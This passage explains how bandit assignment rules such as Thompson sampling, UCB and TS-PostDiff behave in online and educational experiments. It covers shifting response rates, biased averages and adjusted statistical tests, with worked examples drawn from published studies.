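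Che and colleagues' own method plans for the number of batches left. After each batch, it treats the arms' averages as normally distributed, simulates how the experiment might continue, and chooses the best fixed schedule of assignments for the remaining batches. It beat an equal split in 60.5% of settings, and did 6.9% worse on average when it lost. The test doesn't show how much infrequent updates contributed to the bandits' poor results, because the effects in the ASOS data also changed considerably from day to day. Che and colleagues attribute many of the failures to rules that relied too heavily on early results, which didn't last.

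## What happens when people's behaviour changes during the experiment?

When people respond better on some days than on others, an arm's running average depends partly on which days it got its participants. A bandit rule keeps changing each arm's share of participants, so it can compare one arm's results from good days with another's from bad days and favour an inferior arm. Amazon researchers have seen this happen with Thompson sampling in live tests. Comparing arms only within the same day solves the problem if the gaps between arms stay fairly steady. If the gaps change, a rule also has to discount or discard old results, which raises regret when nothing has changed.

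### A better message with a lower average

Suppose a website has 2,000 visitors a day and can show them message A or message B. On Friday, the click rates are 10% for A and 12% for B. On Saturday, more visitors are only browsing, and the rates fall to 5% and 6%. The site uses Thompson sampling with flat priors and updates it overnight.

The rule splits Friday's visitors evenly. After Friday's results, the posterior probability that B is better is 92%, so B gets 92% of Saturday's visitors.

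| | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| Friday | 100 clicks from 1,000 visitors (10.0%) | 120 clicks from 1,000 visitors (12.0%) |
| Saturday | 8 clicks from 160 visitors (5.0%) | 110 clicks from 1,840 visitors (6.0%) |
| Both days | 108 clicks from 1,160 visitors (9.3%) | 230 clicks from 2,840 visitors (8.1%) |

B did better on both days, but A has the higher running average. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It happened because the split changed between days, so 86% of A's visitors came on Friday, when everyone clicked more, compared with 35% of B's. With an even split on both days, the averages would have been 7.5% for A and 9% for B. A constant 90/10 split would also have put B ahead, because the same share of each message's visitors would have come on Friday.

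Thompson sampling treats all of a message's results as draws from one fixed click rate, so it gives A about 90% of Sunday's visitors. If Sunday's click rates match Friday's, A's average rises, and its share climbs to about 97% on Monday. UCB1 uses the same running averages, so it can make the same mistake.

### Thompson sampling in Amazon's live tests

*Best of Three Worlds* (Fiez, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened when Amazon used bandit rules to choose marketing content. It first looks at experiments that split participants evenly among the arms. Response to every arm varied considerably from day to day, with no consistent pattern, while the gaps between arms were steadier.

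They then ran dozens of live tests, each with two equal-sized groups that had the same arms. In one group, Thompson sampling assigned the arms. In the other, an elimination rule they had designed split participants evenly and dropped an arm once the data showed that it was worse. Until it drops an arm, this rule works like an ordinary A/B test, so its data can be used to check Thompson sampling's choices.

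In one test with four arms, the elimination rule dropped arm 1 after two weeks. Thompson sampling ended the test with nearly all its participants on that arm. The process took about a week:

1. From day 22 to day 25, Thompson sampling gave arm 1 almost no participants. Response to all the arms fell, which lowered the running averages of the others. Arm 1's average stayed where it was because it had almost no new results.
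2. Arm 1 now looked better by comparison, so its share began to grow.
3. Between days 26 and 30, response to all the arms rose. Arm 1 was now getting the most participants, so its average rose the most.
4. The higher average brought arm 1 still more participants, and after day 30 it got nearly all of them.

The elimination rule collected no data on arm 1 after dropping it, so that group's data alone can't show that the arm was still the worst in the final weeks. Comparing the two groups gives better evidence. Towards the end of the test, people in the elimination group, who saw only arms 2 to 4, responded better on average than people in the Thompson sampling group, nearly all of whom saw arm 1.

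In a second test, Thompson sampling gave arm 2 the vast majority of participants for much of the time, although arm 2 had the lowest estimated total reward in the evenly split group. This is weaker evidence of a mistake, because the gaps were so small that the elimination rule never dropped an arm, and arm 2 may have come last by chance. The two groups also had almost identical average rewards, so users lost little or nothing under Thompson sampling. Its data were still misleading, because anyone who ran a standard significance test on them midway through would have concluded that arm 2 was better than the others.

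Thompson sampling sometimes had a higher average reward than the elimination rule. In a test where response changed only mildly, the difference was 2.45%, even though Thompson sampling assigned most participants to inferior arms in some periods.

Fiez and colleagues say that failures of this kind happen regularly, but they give no count. They designed the competing rule and picked out a handful of tests that they found particularly interesting. Their results show that Thompson sampling can move nearly everyone to an inferior arm in a working commercial system, but they don't show how often this happens.

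### Estimating what each arm would have earned

When people's responses change from day to day, "the best arm" needs a definition. Fiez and colleagues use the arm with the highest cumulative gain, which is the total reward it would have earned if every participant had received it. If n_t people take part on day t and arm i's true average reward that day is μ(i,t), its cumulative gain is the sum of n_t × μ(i,t) over all days. The arm with the highest total can still be worse than another on some days.

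To estimate this total, the site divides the reward that an arm collected each day by the arm's assignment probability that day, and adds up the results. An arm with an 8% assignment probability collects, on average, 8% of the reward it would have earned from everyone, so dividing by 0.08 gives an unbiased estimate of the full amount. In the example:

- For A, 100/0.5 + 8/0.08 = 200 + 100 = 300 clicks.
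- For B, 120/0.5 + 110/0.92 = 240 + 120 = 360 clicks.

Out of 4,000 visitors, these are rates of 7.5% and 9%, the same as an even split on both days would give. The estimator can't produce Simpson's paradox, because an arm that does better on each day also has the higher total.

However, dividing by a small probability magnifies the effect of chance. One extra click for A would add 2 to its total on Friday but 12.5 on Saturday. The estimated lead of 60 clicks has a standard error of about 46, compared with 35 if the site had kept an even split. With an assignment probability of 1 in 1,000, a single click would add 1,000 to the total. The estimator therefore works badly when the rule has almost stopped assigning users to an arm.

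If the gap between two arms is the same every day, the site can reduce this noise by averaging the daily gaps and giving less weight to days when either arm had few participants. In the example, Friday would count for 77% of the average and Saturday for 23%.

### Dropping arms instead of shrinking their shares

The elimination rule avoids small assignment probabilities by giving an arm either an equal share or nothing:

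1. It starts with all the arms in contention.
2. Each day, it gives every arm still in contention the same assignment probability.
3. At the end of the day, it estimates the difference in cumulative gain between each pair of these arms.
4. It drops an arm for good if another arm's estimated gain is higher by more than a margin C.
5. It continues until one arm is left.

The margin has to allow for the fact that the rule checks the results every day, which gives luck many chances to produce a large difference. Fiez and colleagues use

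C = √((V + ρ) × ln((V + ρ) / (ρδ²))),

where V is the estimated variance of the difference and ρ is a constant that the designer sets in advance. They usually allow a 10% chance of error and set δ to that figure divided by the number of arms.

Suppose the website's click rates alternated between Friday's and Saturday's, and the results matched the true rates exactly. With δ at 0.05 and ρ at 5,000, the rule would drop A after nine days, when B's lead was 280 clicks and C was 267. By then, showing A to 9,000 visitors would have lost 140 clicks.

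Fiez and colleagues also replayed a past experiment 100 times, with 10,000 participants a day and one arm that was best every day. Thompson sampling had the lowest regret, but it almost never produced enough data to confirm which arm was best. The elimination rule had nearly the same regret and identified the best arm sooner than any other rule they tried. In one live test, it dropped two of the four arms, both very poor, after three days.

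The rule guarantees at most a 10% chance of dropping an arm that has the highest cumulative gain at the end of every day of the experiment. The arm may lose on individual days, but it must never fall behind in total. A best arm that starts badly and improves later breaks this assumption. The rule never tries a dropped arm again, so dropping it would cause permanent lock-in, which Thompson sampling avoids, at least in theory. Novelty effects like those in Amazon's TSMOO simulations could cause such lock-in.

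### How steady are the gaps?

Kim (2026), in *Odds-Ratio Thompson Sampling*, checked the assumption on data from a different company, ASOS, using 86 comparisons between a new version and the existing one from 71 experiments. For each comparison, Kim measured how much the overall response and the gap between the two versions moved from one period to the next, after subtracting the movement that sampling noise would produce. The measurements are in log odds, where a change of 0.01 means the odds of a success change by about 1%.

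Overall response moved more than the gap between arms in all 86 comparisons, typically 25 times as much. The median standard deviation was 0.34 for overall response and 0.013 for the gap. This supports comparing arms within the same period, but in 49 of the 86 comparisons the gap moved by more than noise could explain. Effects in the ASOS data are small, so even a 1% movement can matter. Movement in the gap may help explain why bandit rules did poorly in Che and colleagues' tests on ASOS data. In a separate log of product recommendations, the gaps moved more than overall response, but clicks were too rare for a firm conclusion.

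Kim's version of Thompson sampling keeps only the comparison between arms, stored as an odds ratio, and estimates the overall level of response afresh at each update. The odds of a click are the chance of a click divided by the chance of no click. In the example, B's odds are 1.23 times A's on Friday and 1.21 times A's on Saturday, although both click rates halve. Ordinary Thompson sampling gives B only about 10% of Sunday's visitors, but Kim's version would give B about 93%.

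Kim simulated ten arms with click rates around 3%, updating the rules 40 times with 100,000 participants in each batch. When the overall level of response jumped at random between updates, ordinary Thompson sampling finished with an average of 63% of participants on the best arm, and fewer than half in 7 of 20 runs. The odds-ratio version finished with 99.7% and had a fifth as much regret. With an even split at every update, ordinary Thompson sampling's running averages identified the best arm however large the jumps were, which confirms that the changing split causes the error. Jumps up to twice the gap between neighbouring arms did little harm to ordinary Thompson sampling, but jumps six times the gap made it perform very badly.

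Odds-ratio Thompson sampling had a much smaller benefit in simulations based on the ASOS experiments. Ordinary Thompson sampling gave the better arm less than half of the participants in 27 of the 71 experiments, compared with 11 for the odds-ratio version. But expected clicks under the two rules differed by less than 0.1% in 58 experiments, because the arms were nearly equal.

A one-off change to a page can cause the same problem as daily fluctuations. *Odds-Ratio Thompson Sampling to Control for Time-Varying Effect* (Kim and Kim, 2020) used 18 days of data on four advertising listings in a mobile app. On the eleventh day, the company moved the listings to the top of the screen, which more than doubled page views and lowered click rates. In a simulation based on these data, the odds-ratio rule earned about 3.9% more clicks than ordinary Thompson sampling, with most of the gain in the two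 days after the move. The paper gives no uncertainty estimate for that figure.

### When different days favour different arms

Different arms can also do best on different days of the week. Suppose a shop tests two prices over two days and wants to keep one of them. Price A earns a profit of 5 per customer on both days. Price B earns 3 on Monday and 9 on Tuesday, so it earns more on average. If profits didn't vary between customers, ordinary Thompson sampling would try both prices on Monday, record profits of 5 and 3, and charge A from then on, so it would never record B's Tuesday profit.

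Qin and Russo (2023), in *Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation*, propose a corrected version called deconfounded Thompson sampling. It aims to find the arm with the best average over the whole week:

1. The rule keeps a posterior for each arm's average reward on each day of the week, including days that haven't happened yet.
2. When a participant arrives, it draws a value for every arm on every day.
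3. It averages each arm's seven draws and assigns the arm with the highest average, whatever day it is.

On Monday, the rule's estimates for the other six days are still uncertain, so several arms could have the highest average for the week and the rule keeps trying them. By Sunday, it has data on every plausible arm from each day.

Qin and Russo simulated a week with 100 participants a day. Each arm had its own average, each day had its own effect on all arms, and each combination of arm and day had a further effect. They compared the corrected rule with ordinary Thompson sampling, an elimination rule, an even rotation through the arms and a UCB rule with the same correction. They then chose each rule's final arm by applying the correct model to the data collected under that rule.

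When participants from different days arrived in random order, every rule made a nearly optimal final choice. When the days came in their normal order, corrected Thompson sampling, the elimination rule and the even rotation still chose well, and corrected Thompson sampling had the least regret during the week. Ordinary Thompson sampling and the corrected UCB rule chose badly because they hadn't collected the data they needed.

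The UCB rule failed because it often gave all of a day's participants the same arm. Qin and Russo explain this with two arms, two days and rewards that don't vary between participants. Each arm's average reward on each day has a prior mean of 0, with a variance of 1 for arm 1 and 3 for arm 2. The UCB rule starts with arm 2 because it is more uncertain. If arm 2 earns a reward of 1 on Monday, the estimate of its two-day average rises to 0.5. The remaining uncertainty, a standard deviation of 0.87, is all about Tuesday, so more trials on Monday can't reduce it. Arm 1's two-day average still has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so arm 2 has the higher score however large the bonus is. The rule therefore gives arm 2 to everyone on Monday, which leaves arm 1's reward that day unknown.

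Corrected Thompson sampling would give arm 1 to the second Monday participant with about 33% probability, so it would soon try both arms. Qin and Russo think a UCB rule could also work if it chose randomly among high-scoring arms.

The simulation drew its effects from the same distributions that the corrected rules used as their prior, so it doesn't show what happens when the prior is wrong. Qin and Russo call the choice of prior delicate and suggest setting it from past experiments. The method also assumes that later weeks will resemble the test week.

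### Why a change of best arm takes so long to notice

Correcting for shared ups and downs doesn't help if a trailing arm becomes the best one partway through. Ordinary bandit rules respond slowly to this change, partly because they average over all past results. If a leader has 9,800 results and its true average suddenly drops, its running average takes another 9,800 results to fall half as far.

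Rules that explore little also have hardly any new data on the other arms. In the earlier example, where rewards have a variance of 1 and one arm trails by 0.3 points, the number of participants between a UCB rule's trials of the trailing arm is about 4.5% of the number so far. After 10,000 participants, the rule tries that arm about once in 450, and after a million, about once in 45,000. If the arm improves after a million participants, tens of thousands more may arrive before anyone is assigned to it.

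Thompson sampling can take even longer. After 200 trials of the trailing arm, its chance of trying that arm again is about 1 in 90,000 for each participant, and each new result is averaged with the 200 old ones. If the arm suddenly became 0.3 points better than the leader and every new result were exactly that good, Thompson sampling would still need about 750,000 participants before the arm's average caught up.

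Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, prove that this weakness is unavoidable for any rule whose regret grows only logarithmically when nothing changes. With sudden changes, such a rule's regret must grow at least about as fast as T/ln(T), where T is the number of participants. This is because the rule gives a trailing arm only about ln(T) participants, up to a constant factor. If the arm gets 307 participants out of a million, there must be a stretch of more than 3,000 participants in which nobody gets it. The rule can't detect an improvement that begins and ends within that stretch.

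### Rules that forget

The usual remedy is to give old results less weight or none. A discounting rule multiplies the weight of every past result by a factor slightly below 1 each time a participant arrives. With a factor of 0.999, a result counts half as much after about 700 participants, and all past results together never count for more than about 1,000 new ones. A sliding-window rule uses only the results of the last τ participants. Both methods work with UCB and with Thompson sampling. Garivier and Moulines's sliding-window UCB calculates both the average and the exploration bonus from the window alone. The bonus of an arm that is rarely chosen grows quickly as its old trials drop out of the window, so the rule soon tries it again.

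Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò (2024), in *Sliding-Window Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Settings*, analyse Thompson sampling with a sliding window. Each arm's posterior uses only its successes and failures from a window of recent rounds. An arm with no trials in the window returns to its flat prior, so it has a good chance of drawing a high value.

When behaviour doesn't change, forgetting sends more participants to the inferior arm, because the rule has to keep relearning which arm is worse. The table shows the approximate share of participants that a sliding-window UCB rule gives to the inferior arm in the example with a gap of 0.3. The bonus is √(2 ln(τ)/n), where n is the arm's number of trials in the window, and each share is calculated from the split at which both arms have equal scores.

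| Window | Share given to the inferior arm | Out of a million participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 participants | 7.8% | 78,000 |
| 10,000 participants | 1.6% | 16,000 |
| 100,000 participants | 0.23% | 2,300 |
| No window | 0.03% | 300 |

A longer window makes this loss smaller but keeps misleading results for longer after a change. For sliding-window Thompson sampling, Fiandri and colleagues prove an upper limit on how often the rule picks an inferior arm. Ignoring constants, it is

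(number of changes) × τ + T × ln(τ) / (gap² × τ).

The first term covers the period after each change when the window still contains old results, and the second covers the loss from relearning. The best window is roughly √(T ln(T) / number of changes), so the designer has to guess how often the best arm will change.

Fiandri and colleagues simulated 50,000 participants and ten arms, and the best arm changed three times. Ordinary Thompson sampling did best until the first change, but then its regret grew quickly and a version with a sliding window of about 2,900 participants soon overtook it. A window of about nine participants did badly because the rule discarded its data before it could settle on any arm. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) also reports that, in simulations, discounted and sliding-window UCB clearly beat UCB1 when rewards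 changed.

Kim found that when behaviour didn't change, discarding 10% of the accumulated evidence at each update lowered the best arm's share of participants from 99% to 93% and roughly doubled regret, for both ordinary Thompson sampling and the odds-ratio version. In the simulations based on ASOS data, discarding evidence at the same rate helped the odds-ratio version in only 26 of 71 experiments and raised its regret on average.

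Forgetting also did not help ordinary Thompson sampling handle random jumps in overall response, because the level changed at every update and recent results were as misleading as old ones. When Kim also let the gaps between arms drift, only the rule that combined odds ratios with gradual forgetting ended with most participants on the best arm. It gave that arm 60.5% of participants, compared with about 42% for the odds-ratio rule without forgetting and 30% for ordinary Thompson sampling.

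### When new information soon expires

Forgetting rules can also explore too much, because they don't account for how long new information will stay useful. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) gives an extreme example. A player chooses between two coins and earns $1 for each head. The first coin is known to land heads 99% of the time. The second is equally likely to be one that always lands heads or one that always lands tails, and before each toss there is a 99% chance that it is replaced by a new coin chosen the same way. The player should always toss the first coin, because the second will almost certainly be replaced before the player can use what a toss reveals.

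Thompson sampling picks the second coin whenever it draws an estimate that the coin always lands heads, which happens on at least 49.5% of tosses. As a result, it earns at most 75 cents a toss instead of 99. Sliding windows and discounting don't solve this, because they change how Thompson sampling estimates each coin's chance of heads but not how it decides which coin to explore.

Liu and colleagues propose a rule called predictive sampling, which draws a plausible sequence of future rewards for each arm, calculates the arm's expected current reward given that sequence, and picks the arm with the highest. Future tosses of the second coin give almost no information about the current one, so the coin's expected payment stays close to 50 cents and the rule picks the first coin. In their simulations, predictive sampling consistently did better than Thompson sampling and other rules designed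 for changing rewards. The exact calculation is too slow for complicated models of how rewards change, so Liu and colleagues use an approximation for those.

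## Can the data show which arm is better?

Even when people behave the same way throughout an experiment, data from a bandit rule are harder to interpret than data from an A/B test. An arm that starts badly gets few further participants, so its average often stays too low, and its small sample makes that average imprecise. Standard significance tests then produce too many false positives when the arms are equal and miss too many real differences. A better analysis can reduce the false positives, but it can't replace the missing data. Collecting that data requires assigning more participants to the trailing arm, which reduces reward.

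### Why observed averages run low

*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias and How to Correct for It* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Suppose a homework site has two hints, and each works for half of students. The site shows each hint to one student, then shows the third student the hint with the higher average, or hint 1 if they are tied. The first two results have four equally likely combinations.

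| First two results | Hint for the third student | Hint 1's expected final average |
|---|---|---|
| Both hints succeed | Hint 1 | 75% |
| Only hint 1 succeeds | Hint 1 | 75% |
| Only hint 2 succeeds | Hint 2 | 0% |
| Both hints fail | Hint 1 | 25% |

Over many repetitions, hint 1's average is therefore 43.75%, although its true rate is 50%. The whole shortfall comes from the third row. If hint 1 had been shown to another student in that row too, its expected average there would have been 25%, and its overall average would have been 50%. Hint 2's average is also 6.25 points too low.

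An arm that starts with lucky results keeps getting participants, so its average falls back toward its true value, while an arm that starts with unlucky results gets fewer, so its average tends to stay too low. Nie and colleagues prove that this biases the average of every arm downward, including the best one, under the greedy rule, a UCB rule and Thompson sampling. The only exception is an arm whose number of participants doesn't depend on its own results.

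The proof applies when the analyst chooses the arm and the experiment's length in advance. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that stopping an experiment when an arm looks good, or reporting whichever arm came out ahead, biases the estimate upward instead. In the three-student example, the higher of the two final averages has an expected value of 69%. Reporting only the winner's success rate therefore overstates it by 19 points on average, even though each hint's own average is biased low.

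Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, worked out the size of the bias for UCB rules that add f(T)/√n to an arm's average. For UCB1, f(T) is √(2 ln T). Over a long horizon T, the bias of an arm with n participants and reward variance σ² is approximately

−2σ² × (1 − 1/m) / (f(T) × √n),

where m is the number of arms tied for best. For an inferior arm, the term in brackets is replaced by 1. For a single best arm it is 0, and the remaining bias is negligible.

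If two hints both work for half of students, this bias lowers each hint's average by about 0.08 percentage points after 10,000 students, or 12% of its standard error. After a million students, both the bias and the standard error are smaller, but the bias is still about 10% of the standard error. For a worse arm, the small sample is a bigger problem than the bias. If the hints' success rates are 60% and 40%, UCB1 gives the worse hint to about 310 of 10,000 students. That hint's average is about 0.6 points too low, but its standard error is 2.8 points.

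More exploration reduces the bias but increases regret. Wang and colleagues show that within this family of rules, halving the bias relative to the standard error quadruples regret.

### Thompson sampling in three university classes

In *Challenges in Statistical Analysis of Data Collected by a Bandit Algorithm*, Williams, Nogas and colleagues (2021) used Thompson sampling in the online homework of three university courses. After a student attempted a problem, the system showed one of several support messages, and the student rated how helpful it was from 0 to 10. The table shows these ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

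| Course | Message | Students | Average rating | Chance of getting the next student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quantitative explanation | 46 | 0.73 | 23% |
| 1 | Explanation by analogy | 56 | 0.75 | 77% |
| 2 | Answer only | 2 | 0.25 | 0% |
| 2 | Hint | 6 | 0.58 | 0% |
| 2 | Worked solution | 60 | 0.79 | 100% |
| 3 | Feedback | 18 | 0.90 | 48% |
| 3 | Feedback and a prompt to review | 18 | 0.91 | 52% |

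In the second course, the rule had settled completely on the worked solution, but a standard test couldn't confirm that it was better than the answer alone (p = 0.08), because only two students had seen the answer alone. The rule settled unusually quickly because the researchers had counted each rating ten times to make it learn faster in a small class. If they had counted each rating once, the posterior probability that the worked solution was best would have been 86%. The classes were so small that an even split might also have missed real differences.

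The instructors liked that the results helped their current students, not only later ones, but they worried about what they could conclude from the data. Williams and colleagues therefore simulated experiments with two arms, yes-or-no rewards and 785 students. With that many students, an even split gives a test about an 80% chance, called its power, of detecting a difference between success rates of 55% and 45%.

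The main test was the Wald test, which divides the difference between the two averages by its standard error. A result above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a detected difference. With an even split between equal arms, the test wrongly detects a difference 5% of the time. The table gives the results of 5,000 simulated experiments for each assignment rule and each pair of success rates.

| Assignment and analysis | False positives (50% against 50%) | Power (55% against 45%) |
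|---|---|---|
| Even split, Wald test | 5.0% | 81% |
| Thompson sampling, Wald test | 13.4% | 56% |
| Thompson sampling, results weighted by assignment probability | 11.0% | 36% |
| Thompson sampling, cut-off from simulations of the rule | 4.5% | 17% |
| Greedy with 10% random assignment, Wald test | 6.3% | 39% |

The success rates never changed in these simulations, so the false positives come from chance leads between equal arms rather than from changes in people's behaviour, as in Amazon's live experiments. Across all the runs, both arms' averages were too low by a mean of about 2.3 points. By Wang and colleagues' formula, UCB1's would be only about 0.35 points too low. The two averages typically differed by 6.2 points, compared with 2.8 under an even split.

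Adding students doesn't solve this, because however many students there are, Thompson sampling still splits them unevenly between equally good arms. The steadier versions of the rule and Han's wider confidence intervals, described earlier, address this case.

When the arms did differ, Thompson sampling exaggerated the gap but detected it less often than an even split did. The worse arm's average was 40.5% instead of 45%, so the estimated gap was 14 points instead of 10. But the worse arm got only about 14% of the students, which made the standard error of the gap almost one and a half times as large as under an even split. Thompson sampling produced about 28 more correct answers among the 785 students than an even split did.

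The assignment probability is not good evidence either. One arm ended with a probability of at least 90% in 33% of runs when the arms were equal and in 87% of runs when they differed by 10 points. Someone who initially thought these two cases equally likely should therefore be only about 73% sure that the arms differ after seeing a probability that high.

### Weighting by assignment probability

Inverse-probability weighting, which the cumulative-gain estimates in the previous section also use, gives more weight to results from less likely assignments. In Williams and colleagues' simulations with equal arms, weighting cut the bias from 2.3 points to about 0.3 but barely reduced the false positives. The two arms' biases are about the same size, so they mostly cancel in the difference between the averages. The false positives come from that difference varying widely between runs, and dividing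 by small probabilities makes it vary more. The test also used the usual standard-error formula, which ignores the noise added by the weights.

A "doubly robust" estimator reduces this noise by weighting only the surprise in each result. Dimakopoulou, Ren and Zhou (2021), in *Online Multi-Armed Bandits with Adaptive Inference*, explain that each participant contributes a score for every arm:

- If the participant got a different arm, the score is the arm's average so far.
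- If the participant got this arm, the score is the average so far plus (reward − average so far) / assignment probability.

For example, suppose a hint's average so far is 0.4 and a student has a 10% chance of seeing it. The score is 6.4 if the student sees the hint and succeeds, −3.6 if the student sees it and fails, and 0.4 if the student sees the other hint. These scores average to the hint's true success rate. If that rate is 40%, their variance is 2.4, compared with 3.8 for plain weighting.

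The scores are still very noisy when the assignment probability is tiny, and a few of them can dominate the estimate. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues therefore give the noisier scores less weight in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (2019). One of their schemes weights each score by the square root of the assignment probability, so every participant adds about the same variance.

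Suppose an arm with a 40% success rate goes to half of the first 500 students and to 1% of the next 500. The doubly robust estimate has a standard error of about 11 points with equal weights and about 4 points with square-root weights, slightly more than the 3 points of an ordinary average. Unlike the ordinary average, the estimate with square-root weights follows a normal distribution in large samples, so standard tests and confidence intervals are valid. This holds only if the arm's chance of being assigned never falls too close to zero.

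These methods work with Thompson sampling because the site can calculate and log each assignment probability, but they don't work with UCB1, which gives the chosen arm a probability of 1 and every other arm a probability of 0.

In simulations of a breast-cancer trial, *Bayesian adaptive randomization in the I-SPY2 sequential multiple assignment randomized trial* reports that a weighted estimator had the smallest bias overall, although every estimator gave somewhat low estimates under adaptive assignment. More aggressive adaptation identified the best sequence of treatments more often, but in many cases the resulting confidence intervals contained the true value less often.

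The weighted estimate can also guide the assignments. Dimakopoulou and colleagues built a version of Thompson sampling that draws from a distribution centred on this estimate instead of the ordinary average. In 20 simulated problems and one based on a Netflix A/B test, this version had lower regret than ordinary Thompson sampling and UCB, and needed fewer participants to identify the best arm.

### Tests designed for the rule

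Another approach keeps the ordinary averages and changes the cut-off for calling a difference significant. Williams and colleagues simulated Thompson sampling many times with equally good arms, and the Wald statistic went beyond ±2.6 in 5% of runs. Using 2.6 instead of 1.96 as the cut-off removed the excess false positives but reduced power to 17%.

*A Statistically Reliable Optimization Framework for Bandit Experiments in Scientific Discovery* (Li, Rafferty and colleagues, 2026) extended this method to any bandit rule and most common tests. An experimenter doesn't know the success rate the arms would share if they were equal, so the method estimates it from the pooled data. In the paper's simulations, the false positive rate stayed close to 5% for shared success rates from 10% to 90%.

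Li, Rafferty and colleagues report a power of 52% for Thompson sampling with 200 participants and success rates of 60% and 40%. Williams and colleagues found 17% in their simulation. The two problems are about equally hard, since an even split has roughly 80% power in both, so the results are difficult to reconcile. One possible reason for the gap is that Li, Rafferty and colleagues used a one-sided cut-off here, as they do in their table of false positives, although they describe the test as two-sided.

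An older method, the adaptive randomization test, holds the sequence of rewards fixed and reruns the bandit algorithm's random choices. The test has only 5% power on data from UCB, no better than chance, because UCB makes the same choices in every rerun.

*Efficient Inference Without Trading-off Regret in Bandits* (2021) proposes a test for Thompson sampling that counts how many times a new arm's assignment probability was above its share in an even split. If the arm is better, the count grows without limit. The count can also be high for an arm that is merely lucky, because a chance lead tends to last.

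No test can make up for missing data. Li, Rafferty and colleagues prove that, when both hypotheses specify every arm's rewards exactly, the standard likelihood-ratio test with a simulated cut-off is the most powerful test for data collected under a given rule. The remaining way to gain power is to collect more data. They found that with a gap of 20 points between arms, an even split needs about 200 participants for 80% power, while Thompson sampling can need around 2,000.

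### Top-two Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling is slow to confirm which arm is best because it tests the other arms less as the evidence for one arm grows. Once the posterior probability that an arm is best reaches 95%, only about one participant in 20 gets a different arm. *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification* (Russo, 2018) proposes the top-two rule that Amazon's TSMOO also uses. With a fixed probability, such as one half, the rule assigns the arm that Thompson sampling picks. Otherwise, it draws again until it gets a different arm and assigns that one.

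When the probability is set to one half, the best arm ends up with half of the participants. The rest go mostly to the arms that are hardest to tell apart from it, and few go to arms that are clearly bad.

Russo simulated five arms with success rates of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. Thompson sampling needed over 60% more participants than the top-two version to reach 95% confidence in which arm was best, and over 250% more to reach 99%. An even split needed more than twice as many as the top-two version to reach the same confidence.

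The difference grows with the confidence required. In the long run, Thompson sampling gives an inferior arm only about Lai and Robbins's minimum number of participants, so after T participants in total, the doubt about whether that arm is really worse is still roughly 1/T. Cutting that doubt to a tenth takes about ten times as many participants. The top-two rule gives each arm a fixed share of participants, so each tenfold cut in doubt takes about the same number of additional participants.

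With two arms, the top-two rule with a probability of one half is an even split. Higher probabilities mix Thompson sampling with random assignment.

### TS-PostDiff

A fixed amount of random assignment is wasteful when one arm is clearly better. Li, Nogas and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm for Adaptive Experiments that Trade-off Statistical Analysis with Reward*, designed a rule for two arms, TS-PostDiff, that assigns at random mainly while the arms look alike. The experimenter chooses a threshold for a small difference, such as 10 percentage points. For each participant, the rule then works like this:

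1. Draw a success rate for each arm from its posterior.
2. If the two draws differ by less than the threshold, assign an arm by coin toss.
3. Otherwise, draw again and assign the arm with the higher draw.

In simulations, the rule moved towards an even split over time when the true gap was below the threshold, and towards ordinary Thompson sampling when it was above. The table compares the rules over 785 students, with a threshold of 12.5 points. The tests used the standard cut-off of 1.96.

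| | Even split | Thompson sampling | TS-PostDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, equal arms | 5% | 13% | 7% |
| Power, 10-point gap | 80% | 56% | 79% |
| Correct answers, 10-point gap | 393 | 421 | 407 |
| Correct answers, 20-point gap | 393 | 463 | 455 |

Li, Nogas and colleagues also compared three modified versions of Thompson sampling, each tuned to give 6% false positives with 785 students. With a 10-point gap between arms, TS-PostDiff had 80% power, compared with 70% for the top-two rule and 66% for a rule that caps each arm's assignment probability. However, TS-PostDiff earned about nine fewer correct answers than the top-two rule. With a 30-point gap, all three had essentially full power, and TS-PostDiff earned about 28 more correct answers than either other rule.

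TS-PostDiff can still go wrong after a bad start. If one arm looks much worse by chance, the draws differ by more than the threshold, so the rule behaves like Thompson sampling just when the neglected arm needs more data. The rule suits experiments with a fixed end, because it can keep sending half the students to the worse arm for as long as it runs. If the true gap is 10 points and the threshold is 12.5, it ends up splitting students evenly, which gives five fewer correct answers per 100 students than the better arm alone would.

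In 2021 the researchers ran ten real educational experiments, each with an even split and TS-PostDiff side by side, and they describe two of them. In one, the threshold was 10 points and the messages performed about equally well, with a gap of 1.6 points among the 473 students in the even split. TS-PostDiff kept assigning its 438 students fairly evenly. In the other, the threshold was 2 points. The gap was 4.5 points among the 584 students in the even split and 6.2 points among the 587 under TS-PostDiff, which assigned more students to the leading message.

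The rule behaved as designed in both experiments, but nobody knows the true gaps between the arms, so the experiments can't show whether it was right to favour the arms it did. A gap of 4.5 points among 584 students is only about one standard error, so the favoured message may have been no better than the other.

The researchers then resampled the second experiment's 1,171 results 10,000 times, with every rule set to a 6% false-positive rate. They detected the gap 46% of the time with TS-PostDiff, 39% with the top-two rule and 37% with the capped rule. TS-PostDiff's success rate was 0.2 percentage points lower than the top-two rule's, a difference of about two correct answers in the whole experiment.

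Another approach is to assign some prior probability to the arms being exactly equal. *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2025) found that this somewhat reduced Thompson sampling's bias and false positives in simulations of clinical trials.

### Earning reward or finding the best arm

A rule that maximises reward during an experiment gives an inferior arm as few participants as it can, but a rule that finds the best arm for later use has to keep testing the arms that perform closest to the leader. This is because the estimated gap between two arms is limited by the data on the less-tested one. Which goal matters more depends on what happens after the experiment.

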